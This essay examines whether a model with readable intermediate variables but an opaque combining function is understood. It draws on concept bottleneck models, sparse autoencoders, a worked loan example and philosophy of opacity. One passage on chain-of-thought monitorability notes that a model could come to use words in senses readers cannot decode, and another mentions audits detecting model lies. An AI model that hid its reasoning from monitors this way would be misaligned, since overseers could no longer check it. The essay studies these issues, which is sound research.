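# Whether a model is understood when its variables are readable but the function combining them is not

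## Models that pass through readable variables

Some machine learning models reach an answer in two stages. The first stage turns raw input, such as the pixels of a knee x-ray, into intermediate quantities that a person can read, such as "bone spur present" or "joint space narrowed". The second stage combines those quantities into the output, here a grade for the severity of arthritis. A doctor can check the intermediate quantities as well as the grade, whereas a network that goes directly from pixels to grades provides only the grade to check. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the design to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals. Networks without readable intermediate quantities soon became more accurate than those systems, and Koh and colleagues set out to show that a model can include such quantities without losing much accuracy.

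In their notation the model is y = f(g(x)), where x is the raw input. The encoder g turns x into a list of readable variables c = g(x), and the combiner f turns c into the output y. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, calls g the "concept encoding map" and f the "concept composition map".

Anyone who can run such a model and display its middle stage can inspect x, c and y. Anyone with the model's files can also print every weight in g and f, but reading a million numbers is not enough to understand what they do together. The encoder is usually a deep network that nobody can follow, and its users check it by comparing its outputs with expert labels. Leaving the combiner unexplained is harder to accept, because it produces the decision. A combiner is opaque when nobody can follow how it gets from c to y, even if every entry of c is readable.

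### Three kinds of system

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the readable variables before training and supply correct values for them in the training data. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points and ten clinical concepts that radiologists already use in grading. For a second task they used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. Training pushes each entry of c towards its label, and the output depends on x only through c, hence "bottleneck". The two stages can learn separately (f from the true concept values), in sequence (f from the encoder's predictions) or jointly, under one objective that weighs errors in the answer against errors in the concepts. On x-rays the joint model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, as root mean square error), and on birds a slightly higher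 one (19.9% of photographs misclassified against 17.5%). Unlike the ordinary network, the bottleneck model allows intervention on the concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that variable and watch the grade change. This shows her how the model uses the variable, but since the knee itself hasn't changed, it isn't evidence about arthritis.

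A sparse autoencoder is used to look for readable variables in a network that was trained without them. Single neurons in such networks make poor variables because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained a small second network on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). Given an activation vector a, the small network computes c = ReLU(Ma + b), where M and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activations as Mᵀc. Training minimises ‖a − Mᵀc‖² + α‖c‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of c, so that only a few entries are active on any one token. Each entry of c is a feature and corresponds to a direction in the space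 of activations. To label a feature, a language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a description, then predicts from that description how active the feature will be on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one layer received labels such as "legal terms and court case references", with scores from −0.11 to 0.57, so some labels are poor hypotheses about what a feature responds to.

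A chain of thought is the text that a language model generates before its answer. The model produces one token at a time and takes each new token back in as input for the next, so the text works as a memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this text is important because of the structure of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and the generated text is the only route back to the early layers. A sufficiently long chain of serial steps therefore has to pass through the text. People can read this text by default, because training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in the ordinary way. The paper claims only that some of the reasoning on hard tasks must appear in the text. Other relevant reasoning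 may not appear there, and a model could in principle come to use words in senses that no reader can decode.

Barbiero points out that a concept bottleneck model and a sparse autoencoder can have the same encoder, a matrix multiplication followed by a simple activation function. They differ in the training objective and in where the variables' meaning comes from. Researchers design the variables of a bottleneck model but discover those of a sparse autoencoder, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that they need not know beforehand which concepts will turn up. A designed variable can carry more information than its name describes, which researchers call leakage, while the risk with a discovered variable is that somebody may guess its name wrongly. Chains of thought fit neither description well. Nobody assigns a meaning to each sentence or needs to label it afterwards,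 because the words already have a public meaning. The training of reasoning models mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the text only indirectly.

The other difference is how often f runs. In the x-ray model, f runs once, taking ten numbers and returning one grade. For a sparse autoencoder, f runs once per token and is far larger. Barbiero lists sparse autoencoders among the systems with a linear combiner. That is correct for the step that rebuilds the activations from the features, but the language model's output also depends on every later layer, and those layers are part of f too. In a chain of thought, the same function runs repeatedly on its own output. If c₁, …, cₜ are the pieces of text so far, the next piece is cₜ₊₁ = f(x, c₁, …, cₜ), and the answer y is the last piece. The question x stays available at every step, so the text is not a strict bottleneck, and a calculation short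 enough to fit between two tokens leaves no trace in it. The greatest possible length of such a calculation is the opaque serial depth.

Strict bottlenecks are less common than the name suggests. A fixed list of concepts may omit something the task needs, which lowers accuracy. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a side channel that lets information reach the output without passing through the concepts, and notes that it makes the model less interpretable. Steerling-8B, a language model presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), has a layer of concepts, from a library of more than 33,000, just before the output. The concepts' contributions are added together, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of a given word. But the model also has a channel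 of unnamed concepts and a residual for whatever the named and unnamed concepts leave out.

### Linear, nonlinear, interaction

Whether anyone can follow f depends heavily on its form. A combiner is linear when it multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds the results:

β₀ + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + βₖcₖ

When the combiner is linear, one number gives the whole effect of one variable, whatever the values of the others. In the original concept bottleneck models, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds but a small three-layer neural network for x-rays. Descriptions of these models often assume the combiner is linear. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) defines it that way, and Madsen and colleagues call linearity the original formulation, which is true only of the bird model. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based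 Sidechannel Models* (2025) more accurately gives both options as typical. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) observe that designers normally choose the combiner's form in advance and use a single expression. They propose models with several expressions, including formulas that a search procedure assembles from operators the user has allowed.

Two kinds of nonlinearity matter here, curvature and interaction. The textbook chapter *GLM, GAM and more* illustrates curvature with bicycle rentals, which rise with temperature at 10 degrees Celsius but fall with it at 30, so no single weight for temperature will fit. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. For example, light rain slightly discourages the chapter's author from cycling, except in the summer rush hour, when it keeps fair-weather cyclists off the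 paths.

*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of the same textbook, illustrates interaction with house prices. A model prices a small house in a bad location at 150,000. It adds 100,000 if the house is big and 50,000 if the location is good, so a big house in a good location comes to 300,000. If the model instead priced that house at 400,000 and left the other three prices unchanged, separate effects of size and location could no longer reproduce all four prices, because the extra 100,000 would depend on size and location together.

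A nonlinear model is still fairly easy to understand if its variables don't interact. In a neural additive model, which Barbiero counts among the exceptions to the linear rule, each variable passes through its own small network and the model adds the outputs, so a user can plot each variable's curve separately. If the variables are yes/no, each one's effect is always linear, because a straight line fits any two points. Any departure from simple addition must then be an interaction.

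### A loan model with eight cases

Suppose a bank's encoder turns each application file into three yes/no variables: steady income, recent default and long residence at one address. Everyone at the bank knows what these mean, and the encoder never gets them wrong. Combiner A is a points card that adds 2 points for steady income, subtracts 1 for a recent default, adds 1 for long residence, and returns "approve" at 2 points or more. Combiner B is a neural network that nobody can follow.

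| Row | Steady income | Recent default | Long residence | Points under A | Combiner A | Combiner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | no | yes | no | −1 | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | yes | no | no | 2 | approve | approve |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | 2 | approve | approve |
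| 8 | yes | no | yes | 3 | **approve** | **refuse** |

The combiners agree on the first seven rows, but on row 8 B refuses the applicant with the best file. Under B, for applicants with a steady income, long residence turns a refusal into an approval if they have a default (row 6 to row 7) and an approval into a refusal if they don't (row 5 to row 8). No points card can reproduce this interaction. Rows 5 and 7 together contain two steady incomes, one default and one long residence, and so do rows 6 and 8, so both pairs have the same combined total on any card. To match B, both rows in the first pair would have to reach the cut-off and both in the second would have to miss it, which is impossible if the combined totals are equal.

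An observer who knows exactly what the three variables mean and has seen the model's outputs for the first seven kinds of case still cannot predict the eighth. Eight rows with two possible outputs each allow 2⁸ = 256 decision tables, and seven known rows reduce these to two. Knowing the form of f would settle which one is correct. If the bank could establish that its combiner was a points card, whatever the weights, then row 8's score would have to equal row 5's score plus row 7's minus row 6's. Rows 5 and 7 reach the cut-off and row 6 does not, so row 8 would also reach it and the output would be "approve".

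Any bank would discover the oddity of B within days, since applicants of the eighth kind are common and eight cases are quick to try. Checking every case becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The 112 yes/no attributes of the bird task give a table of about 5 × 10³³ rows, almost none of which will ever be observed.

### Understood and auditable

The question is whether a person understands how a model y = f(g(x)) decides if they know what every entry of c = g(x) means and can read its value in each case, but cannot follow f. Understanding, in the sense that row 8 tests, means being able to predict the output from the variables, even for unfamiliar combinations, and to say which variables made the difference. Writers on interpretability distinguish semantic transparency (of the variables) from functional transparency (of the function). The observer of combiner B has only semantic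 transparency.

Whether a model can be audited is a separate question from whether it is understood. In an audit, someone other than the builder examines the model and must answer stated questions with evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of leading AI companies as rigorous third-party verification of the developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features of a system that make such an examination possible. Neither definition requires the auditor to understand the combining function.

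The loan model shows that a model can be audited without being understood, and the reverse. An outsider who may submit eight test cases to combiner B will find the refusal in row 8 and can prove it to a regulator without reading any weights. A customer who has memorised the points card understands combiner A completely but has audited nothing, because the encoder at a real bank may misread defaults, or the bank may run a different combiner from the one it publishes. How much access an auditor needs to a model's internals depends on what the auditor has to find out. For estimating a fairness gap, a difference in how a model treats groups of people, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that data and computing power mattered most and that deeper access to the model improved the estimate only marginally. Access mattered much more for detecting a model's lies, though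 its importance varied with the model and the type of lie.

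## Readable variables and a readable function are different properties

Predicting the eighth row of the loan table is one test of understanding. Researchers and philosophers have proposed others, and a model with readable variables but an unreadable function combining them passes some of these and fails the rest. Whether such a model is understood therefore depends largely on which test is right.

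### Parts and wholes

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several possible meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to the prediction in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, each parameter and each calculation has an intuitive explanation.

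A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. If the bank's points card grew to 10,000 lines, each adding or subtracting points for one plain fact about the applicant, every line would still make sense alone, and the only calculation would still be addition. But at one line per second, a clerk would need almost three hours for each applicant, and nobody could survey the whole card. Steerling-8B, with its library of more than 33,000 named concepts, raises the same difficulty in practice. Lipton admits that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thinks human cognition is limited enough that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that being a linear model, rule list or decision tree does not by itself make a model interpretable, since a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

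A three-line card with columns headed V1, V2 and V3 has a readable function but unreadable variables. Anyone can simulate it by hand, but it isn't decomposable because nobody can say what its inputs represent.

A model with readable variables and an opaque combiner is not decomposable by Lipton's definition, because the combiner's inputs have an intuitive explanation but its parameters and calculations do not. Lipton also warns against trusting intuitive explanations too readily where they do exist. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The intuitive explanation of a positive weight, that vaccination causes flu, would be wrong.

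Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that simulatability is also ambiguous, since it could require a person to step through one prediction or every possible prediction. Stepping through one is not enough, because somebody who worked through combiner B's network by hand for row 5 would correctly get "approve" but learn nothing about row 8.

### Predicting every answer

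*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on prediction across all inputs. The definition uses a function m, which is the model and maps inputs to an output, a function h, which is the user's own reasoning, and a translation τ from the model's variables into the user's terms. In the loan model, τ translates a 1 in the first column as "steady income" and a 1 in the output as "approve".

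There are then two routes from an applicant to a decision in words. The user can run the model and translate its output, or translate the inputs and work out the decision herself. The model is interpretable to her if both routes always end at the same answer:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x

Mathematicians draw this as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes when the two routes agree:

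```
model's inputs  --- m --->  model's output
      |                           |
      τ                           τ
      v                           v
user's terms    --- h --->  user's answer
```

The paper calls this property inference equivariance. It depends on the user, and any function could be interpretable to someone with the right h and τ. It also comes in degrees. An observer who assumes combiner B is a points card like A will predict its output correctly on seven of the eight rows, so B is partially interpretable to that observer.

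Agreement on past cases does not guarantee agreement on the next one, so a user who knows nothing else about the function has to compare the two routes for every possible input. With D yes/no inputs, there are 2ᴰ combinations. The paper's example is a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels, which needs a table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a mistake, since the usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰, but the table is still far too large for anyone to check.

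They use readable variables to shrink the table. They start with a set of K concepts, where K is much smaller than D, and call it lossless if the concepts C are as informative about the output Y as the full input X. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They add a condition called conditional interpretability, which means that once the user knows the concepts, no other part of the input gives her any more information about the output.

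I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every input Xⱼ that is not among the concepts

Under these conditions, the user can ignore the pixels and compare the two routes once for each combination of concept values, because each comparison covers every image with those values. With K yes/no concepts, the table has 2ᴷ rows instead of 2ᴰ.

The translation must also be sound, meaning that a word and its translation apply to the same objects. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not, because many red things are not the number one.

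Combiner B shows why correct predictions cannot replace this condition. It approves every applicant with a steady income whose answers on default and long residence are the same, and rejects everyone else. The rule treats default and residence alike, so a user who swapped the two labels would still predict all eight decisions correctly. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar case with digits, in which swapping the labels "zero" and "one" still leads to the right answer about whether the digit is even. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

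By Theorem 1 of the paper, a user can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if the output is conditionally interpretable given a lossless set of K concepts, where K is smaller than D and there is a sound translation for every concept and for the output. The "if" direction holds because there are at most 2ᴷ combinations of concepts to try.

The "only if" half is less secure, because its proof assumes that the user checks the model by filling in a table. If she already knows that the model's score is a weighted sum of D inputs, she can determine the function completely from D + 1 well-chosen observations of the score, since it has only D weights and one constant. She needs no concepts to do this. Knowing the function's form is enough to make the checking manageable, whereas the theorem attributes this to the variables. The paper acknowledges that splitting a function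 into simple pieces with few inputs each can reduce the checking further.

A smaller table can still be too long to check. Ten yes/no concepts give 1,024 rows, which a computer can run through quickly and a patient person could read. But the table for the bird task's 112 attributes is 4,096 times as long as the one for the hundred-pixel image, which was already impossible to check. Even with perfect concepts, nobody could verify the combiner by comparing predictions row by row.

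### Semantic and functional transparency

Someone who has memorised all eight rows of combiner B satisfies the equation for inference equivariance exactly, because she can predict every output from variables whose meaning she knows. But it is doubtful that she understands B. Barbiero and colleagues make the distinction needed here in an appendix. A model has semantic transparency if inference equivariance holds for its variables C, and functional transparency if it also holds for Θ, the structure and parameters of the function.

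Their example is a model that predicts a number y from concepts c by means of a Gaussian, or bell curve:

P(Y = y | C = c; θ, σ²) = 1/√(2πσ²) · exp(−(y − θᵀc)² / 2σ²)

The curve is centred on θᵀc, the sum of the concepts multiplied by their weights, and σ² determines its width. A user who knows what y and c stand for has semantic transparency. For functional transparency, she must also be able to reason correctly about what happens when she changes θ or σ², or even replaces the constant 2π with 3π. If she increases the weight on a yes/no concept, the centre moves up in every case where the concept is present. If she increases σ², the curve widens. Replacing 2π with 3π does not move the centre, but it multiplies the height everywhere by √(2/3), about 0.82, so the area under the curve is no longer 1 and the curve is no longer a probability distribution.

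*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the paper, contains the same example, but there the centre is the value of a single variable. If θᵀc replaces that value, the formula describes a concept bottleneck model with a linear combiner.

The loan combiners differ in the same way. If the bank doubles combiner A's penalty for a recent default from 1 point to 2, a person who knows the card can work out that row 7 falls to 1 point and becomes a refusal, and that no other decision changes. A person who memorised B's table can't tell what would happen if one of the network's weights changed. When the bank retrains its model, the memorised table may be out of date, but anyone who could follow the old card can read the new one.

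Researchers often give a model credit for semantic transparency alone. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) compares architectures and marks concept bottleneck models as semantically transparent whether the combiner is a linear layer or a neural network. The mark is correct, but it leaves out the difference between the two combiners.

A model can also have a clear function and obscure variables. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) distinguishes structural opacity, which concerns how a model computes, from semantic opacity, which concerns what its internal quantities mean, and treats the two as independent. In its example, an engineer relies on a model that forecasts equipment failure from temperature readings. Even if she can trace the computation, the quantities in it may not correspond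 to anything she would recognise in the plant. The paper calls semantic opacity "arguably more consequential", which is plausible for the engineer but less so for the refused applicant in row 8, who knows what every variable means.

In a successor paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make the function part of the definition of interpretability, rather than leaving it to an appendix. Using the language of category theory, they hold that predicting a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. They also require the model to come from a class of functions that the user can reason about, a condition they call structural invariance. On this ground they rule out sparse autoencoders and concept-based models that combine concepts with an arbitrary neural network.

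Their example is the exclusive-or function, which tends to return 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot represent it. A researcher who can also reason about functions with a bend in them can, so the same model is interpretable to her and not to the student. Combiner B has this shape too. Among applicants with a steady income, it refuses exactly those with a "yes" for only one of default and residence. An employee who thinks in points will never make sense of B, while one who thinks in if-then rules can state the whole table in a single sentence.

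This example is in some tension with the exclusion of neural networks. The example concerns whether the user can represent one particular function, but the exclusion applies to a whole family of functions. By the example's standard, a trained network that happened to compute a simple rule would qualify, provided somebody could show that it did. This is easy to show with eight rows, but with 112 attributes it would require a method other than trying every case.

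### Visible structure that is wrong about the world

De Felice and colleagues divide opacity differently, into semantic and causal. A model is semantically opaque to a user if its decisions rely on features that have no interpretable meaning for that user. It is causally opaque if the user cannot understand the causal structure of its decision-making, such as which variables feed into which. Unlike either kind of opacity, what they call causal reliability concerns the world outside the model. A model is causally reliable if the structure of its decision-making matches the real causal mechanisms behind whatever it predicts.

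Their example is a model that classifies pictures of coloured digits as even or odd using two readable concepts, number and colour. The model is causally transparent because the user can see that both concepts feed into the answer. The user can also see that it is causally unreliable, because a digit's colour has nothing to do with whether it is even.

They also ran the case as an experiment. In the training images every odd digit was green, and in the test images every even digit was green. All the models failed the test, including their own, because the encoders had learned the link between colour and parity. They then replaced each model's reading of the number with the correct one, and their own model improved the most, to about 90% accuracy. An algorithm that searches data for causal links had proposed an arrow from colour to parity while they were building their model, but a language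 model used for background knowledge had removed the arrow. The other concept-based models had kept it.

A less artificial example is a lung cancer model with the concepts "smoker" and "cough". If both feed directly into the diagnosis, a reader could conclude that suppressing a cough lowers the risk of cancer. Setting "cough" to "no" may well lower the model's predicted risk, but suppressing a patient's cough does not lower their actual risk. A person can therefore understand a model completely and still find that it is mistaken, which is one of the better reasons for wanting to understand it.

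Seeing the causal structure in this sense is not enough to follow the function. For both loan combiners, the diagram would show three arrows, from income, default and residence to the decision. It would show which variables matter but not how A and B combine them, which is the only way the two differ.

### Philosophers on opacity and understanding

The philosophical discussion of opaque computation began with computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. The relevant elements depend on the process and the person. For example, one mathematician may regard a step as part of a theorem's justification,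 while another finds it too trivial to state.

By this definition, the loan model is opaque even though its variables are readable. Anyone who has to justify a refusal needs to know how the combiner reached it, and the process is opaque to them until they do. Humphreys says that a definition of partial opacity would be easy to construct, but he does not work with one. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. On this account, readable variables can make a model less opaque. A refused applicant who learns that the model recorded a steady income, no default and long residence can rule out a clerical error, which she could not do if she knew only that the computer had refused her. But she still doesn't know why those three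 facts led to a refusal.

Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency, any of which a system can have without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, for example, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the measurements, and reading the code would not reveal this.

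Displaying the readable variables for each case adds to run transparency, letting a radiologist notice that the encoder has labelled an artefact as a bone spur. Neither this display nor access to the weights provides functional transparency. Creel observes that a person with the weights and the input could trace thousands of neurons through to a classification and still not know why the network produced it or how much each neuron contributed. She uses "functional transparency" to mean knowing the rule, while the similar term used by Barbiero and his colleagues also requires the user to reason correctly about changes to the parameters.

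Other philosophers start from understanding instead of opacity. James Woodward holds that a good explanation enables people to answer what-if questions, such as how the outcome would have changed if some factor had been different. Henk de Regt ties understanding to a skill, and says scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation.

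Readable variables make what-if questions easy to pose. De Felice and colleagues describe the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of such questions: what to expect of Y after observing X's value, what Y would be if somebody set X to that value, and what Y would have been in this case if X had been different. Anyone with access to a concept bottleneck model can set "long residence" to "no", run the model and read off the new decision, but they may have had no idea what to expect before running it. De Regt's criterion is harder to meet just by running the model. Someone who knows combiner A can say at once, without adding anything up, that a recent default never helps an applicant. Nobody could tell whether this holds for B without checking, and it does not, because a default turns the refusal in row 8 into the approval in row 7.

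*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* also ties interpretability to forecasting, using the example of Donald Duck in a cold bedroom. His thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display he can't interpret. He turns the wheel from 1 to 6, and later finds that the display has dropped from 3 to 1 and he is sweating. He guesses that turning the wheel up heats the room and lowers the number. To test this, he sets the wheel to 4 and correctly predicts that the room will be comfortable. He can now answer what-if questions about his thermostat without knowing any electronics. If it had a hundred knobs, and an unknown set of them controlled the temperature on any given day, he would have to try every configuration.

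Two trials were enough for Donald because he assumed that the heat rises steadily as the wheel turns. This is an assumption about the form of the function, and thermostats are built to satisfy it. If the dial had behaved like combiner B, his guess about position 4 would have been unreliable.

### The argument and an objection

These accounts suggest an argument for when a person understands a system with readable variables:

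1. Each variable has a meaning that the person grasps.
2. Each variable carries only that meaning.
3. The output depends on the input only through the variables.
4. The person can follow the combiner.

Therefore, the person understands the system.

The conclusion covers how the system gets from the variables to the output, but not the encoder, which may misread an x-ray. If the encoder detects a bone spur that isn't there, for example, a person who understands the system can still explain that the grade was based on that error.

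Each premise excludes a kind of failure that the others allow. Premise 1 excludes the card with columns V1, V2 and V3. Without premise 2, the bank could store "recent default" as a number such as 0.81 or 0.93, with the second decimal place varying by the applicant's postcode. A clerk would read both numbers as "probably defaulted" and miss the postcode information that the card was also adding up. Without premise 3, information could reach the decision without appearing in any variable. Without premise 4, the system could be combiner B.

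Most of this has a counterpart in the formal work. A sound translation ensures the variables have the right meanings, conditional interpretability corresponds to premise 3, and functional transparency corresponds to premise 4. Losslessness has no counterpart and doesn't need one, because a model whose concepts omit something important will make more mistakes but can be understood as well as a more accurate model.

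Premise 4 is the most open to objection because it seems to require too much. Drivers can know what a car's pedals do without understanding its engine. Scientists read instruments whose inner workings they could not describe, and Humphreys notes that philosophers have long debated whether they need to know those workings to trust the display. The argument already allows for an encoder that nobody understands. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* argues more generally that a user can interpret a system at one level without interpreting the level below. If we can understand a model without understanding its encoder, perhaps we can also do so without understanding its combiner.

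One reply is that driving shows competent use, which is different from understanding. When Donald Duck's car won't start, he finds the tank nearly empty, refuels and drives off. The next day it won't start with a full tank, and he needs a mechanic, who finds an oil leak. Donald was a competent driver on both days, but only the mechanic could explain the second breakdown. A bank clerk who has used combiner B for years is in the same position as Donald. She enters the files and reads off the decisions without a mistake, but when the applicant from row 8 asks why she was refused, the clerk can only repeat the three facts on the form.

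The reply is sound, but it concedes too much to the objection, because a driver knows more than the comparison suggests. She knows that pressing the brake slows the car and that pressing it harder slows it more, with the radio on or off and with one passenger or four. This knowledge of how the controls combine holds even for combinations she has never tried, because engineers designed the car that way. In Creel's terms, she knows the rule for the controls without knowing how the machinery carries it out. Premise 4 should require no more than that. To follow a combiner, a person needs a true general account of how the output varies with the variables, but doesn't need to read every weight. Some designers provide such an account by building the combiner from logical rules or a small memory of them. The maker of combiner B supplied none, so its clerk has only the cases she has seen.

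## When a combining function can be followed and when it cannot

In a linear model, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how the function behaves around one case knows how it behaves around all of them. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, gives this as one reason people find linear models readable. He counts decision trees as highly readable too, although they lack this property. A tree uses a series of tests to sort cases into regions, and its output is constant within each region and jumps at the border.

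Combiner B, the loan model that refused its best applicant, is far from linear, but anybody can follow it when it is drawn as a small tree that checks income, then default, then long residence. The points card is linear, but its 10,000 lines are too many for anyone to survey. Räz thinks models of every kind become harder to interpret as their inputs multiply. Premise 4, that the person can follow the combiner, can therefore hold without linearity, but only if the function has a description short enough for a person to use, which some functions lack.

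### Main effects and interactions

One way to find out what kind of description a function allows is to split it into the effects of single variables, pairs, triples and so on:

f(c) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(cᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₖ(c₁, …, cₖ)

Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). The constant f₀ is the average output. A main effect fᵢ is how much the average shifts once cᵢ is known. A pairwise term fᵢⱼ is what two variables contribute together beyond their main effects, and the higher terms continue in the same way. Variance measures how much the output differs from case to case, and *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) defines an interaction as variance that main effects cannot explain. If the variables are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output, so each term has a definite share.

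For yes/no variables the calculation is short. Write uᵢ = +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and suppose that every combination is equally likely. Any function of these variables can be written as a sum of products of the u's, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. This sum is called the function's Fourier expansion. Bun (2022) proves in *Lecture Notes 2* that the function's variance equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term.

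Take AND, which returns 1 if both variables are "yes" and 0 otherwise:

AND = ¼ + ¼u₁ + ¼u₂ + ¼u₁u₂

Each of the three coefficients after the constant has a square of 1/16, so the variance is 3/16. The two main effects carry two thirds of it and the interaction carries one third. For XOR, short for exclusive-or, the expansion is

XOR = ½ − ½u₁u₂

XOR has no main effects, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance. The interaction term in AND is a scaled copy of the one in XOR, and the interaction term in OR is the one in AND with its sign reversed. *Purifying Interaction Effects* therefore describes AND and OR as XOR modified by main effects.

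The interaction share does not measure how hard a function is to follow. AND can be written as a points card, with one point for each "yes" and approval at two points. The score is additive, so the interaction comes entirely from the cut-off. The same is true of combiner A. If all eight rows of the loan table are equally common, interactions account for 4/15 of the variance in its decisions, although no line on the card involves two variables together.

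Combiner B has the expansion ¼(1 + u₁ + u₂u₃ + u₁u₂u₃), where u₁ stands for income, u₂ for default and u₃ for residence. The main effect of income, the default–residence interaction and the three-way interaction each account for a third of the variance. Default and residence have no main effects, so an analyst who compared applicants with and without a default would find that B approves a quarter of each group, and might conclude that default plays no part in its decisions.

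These shares also depend on which cases are common. If each variable is "yes" 90% of the time instead of half the time, the interaction accounts for only 22% of the variance of XOR. Most cases then have two "yes" answers, and near those cases XOR behaves much like a sum. Somebody who studies a combining function on ordinary applicants can therefore find it almost additive and learn little about how it handles rare combinations.

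Parity extends XOR to K variables, returning 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd. All of its variance comes from the interaction term that contains all K variables. Knowing any K − 1 of the variables doesn't improve a guess about the output, but flipping any one variable always changes it. A researcher who tested the variables for average effects, one by one or in pairs, would find no effect.

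Parity is easy to follow for someone who knows the rule, since they only have to count the variables that equal 1 and check whether the total is odd or even. A decision tree for parity is hard to read when K is large, because every path must test all K variables and the tree has 2ᴷ leaves. A decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches can merge, needs only two nodes for each variable after the first, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". The same function can therefore be easy or hard to read depending on how it is represented. A high-order interaction prevents a person from understanding a function by adding up the effects of its variables, but they may still be able to understand it in another way.

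### Counting the possibilities

A table for K yes/no variables has 2ᴷ rows, and each row can have either output, so there are 2 to the power 2ᴷ possible functions. Ten variables allow about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ functions. For the 112 attributes of the bird task, the number of possible functions has about 1.6 × 10³³ digits.

Picking out one function of K binary variables takes 2ᴷ yes/no answers on average, whatever language is used, so most functions have no description much shorter than their own table. For ten variables, the table is a string of 1,024 zeros and ones, which fits on a page. For 112 variables, almost every function's shortest description is too long to write down. Trained combiners are exceptions. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a description of 32 million bits, which is tiny compared with the table but as long as a book of four million characters. An opaque combiner therefore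 already has a comparatively short description, but one that is no use to a person.

Knowing something about the form of a function reduces the number of candidates, though some kinds of knowledge reduce it far more than others:

| What the observer knows | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 2^1,024 | 2^(5.2 × 10³³) |
| It is a points card with a cut-off | 104 | at most 2^100 | at most 2^12,544 |
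| It is monotone, in known directions | 20 | at least 2^252 | at least 2^(3.9 × 10³²) |
| At most three variables matter | 256 | at most 30,720 | at most 58 million |

An additive score has no interactions between variables, so it is defined by one weight per variable and a constant. For 112 variables, that is 113 numbers. Allowing every pair of variables to interact adds another 6,216.

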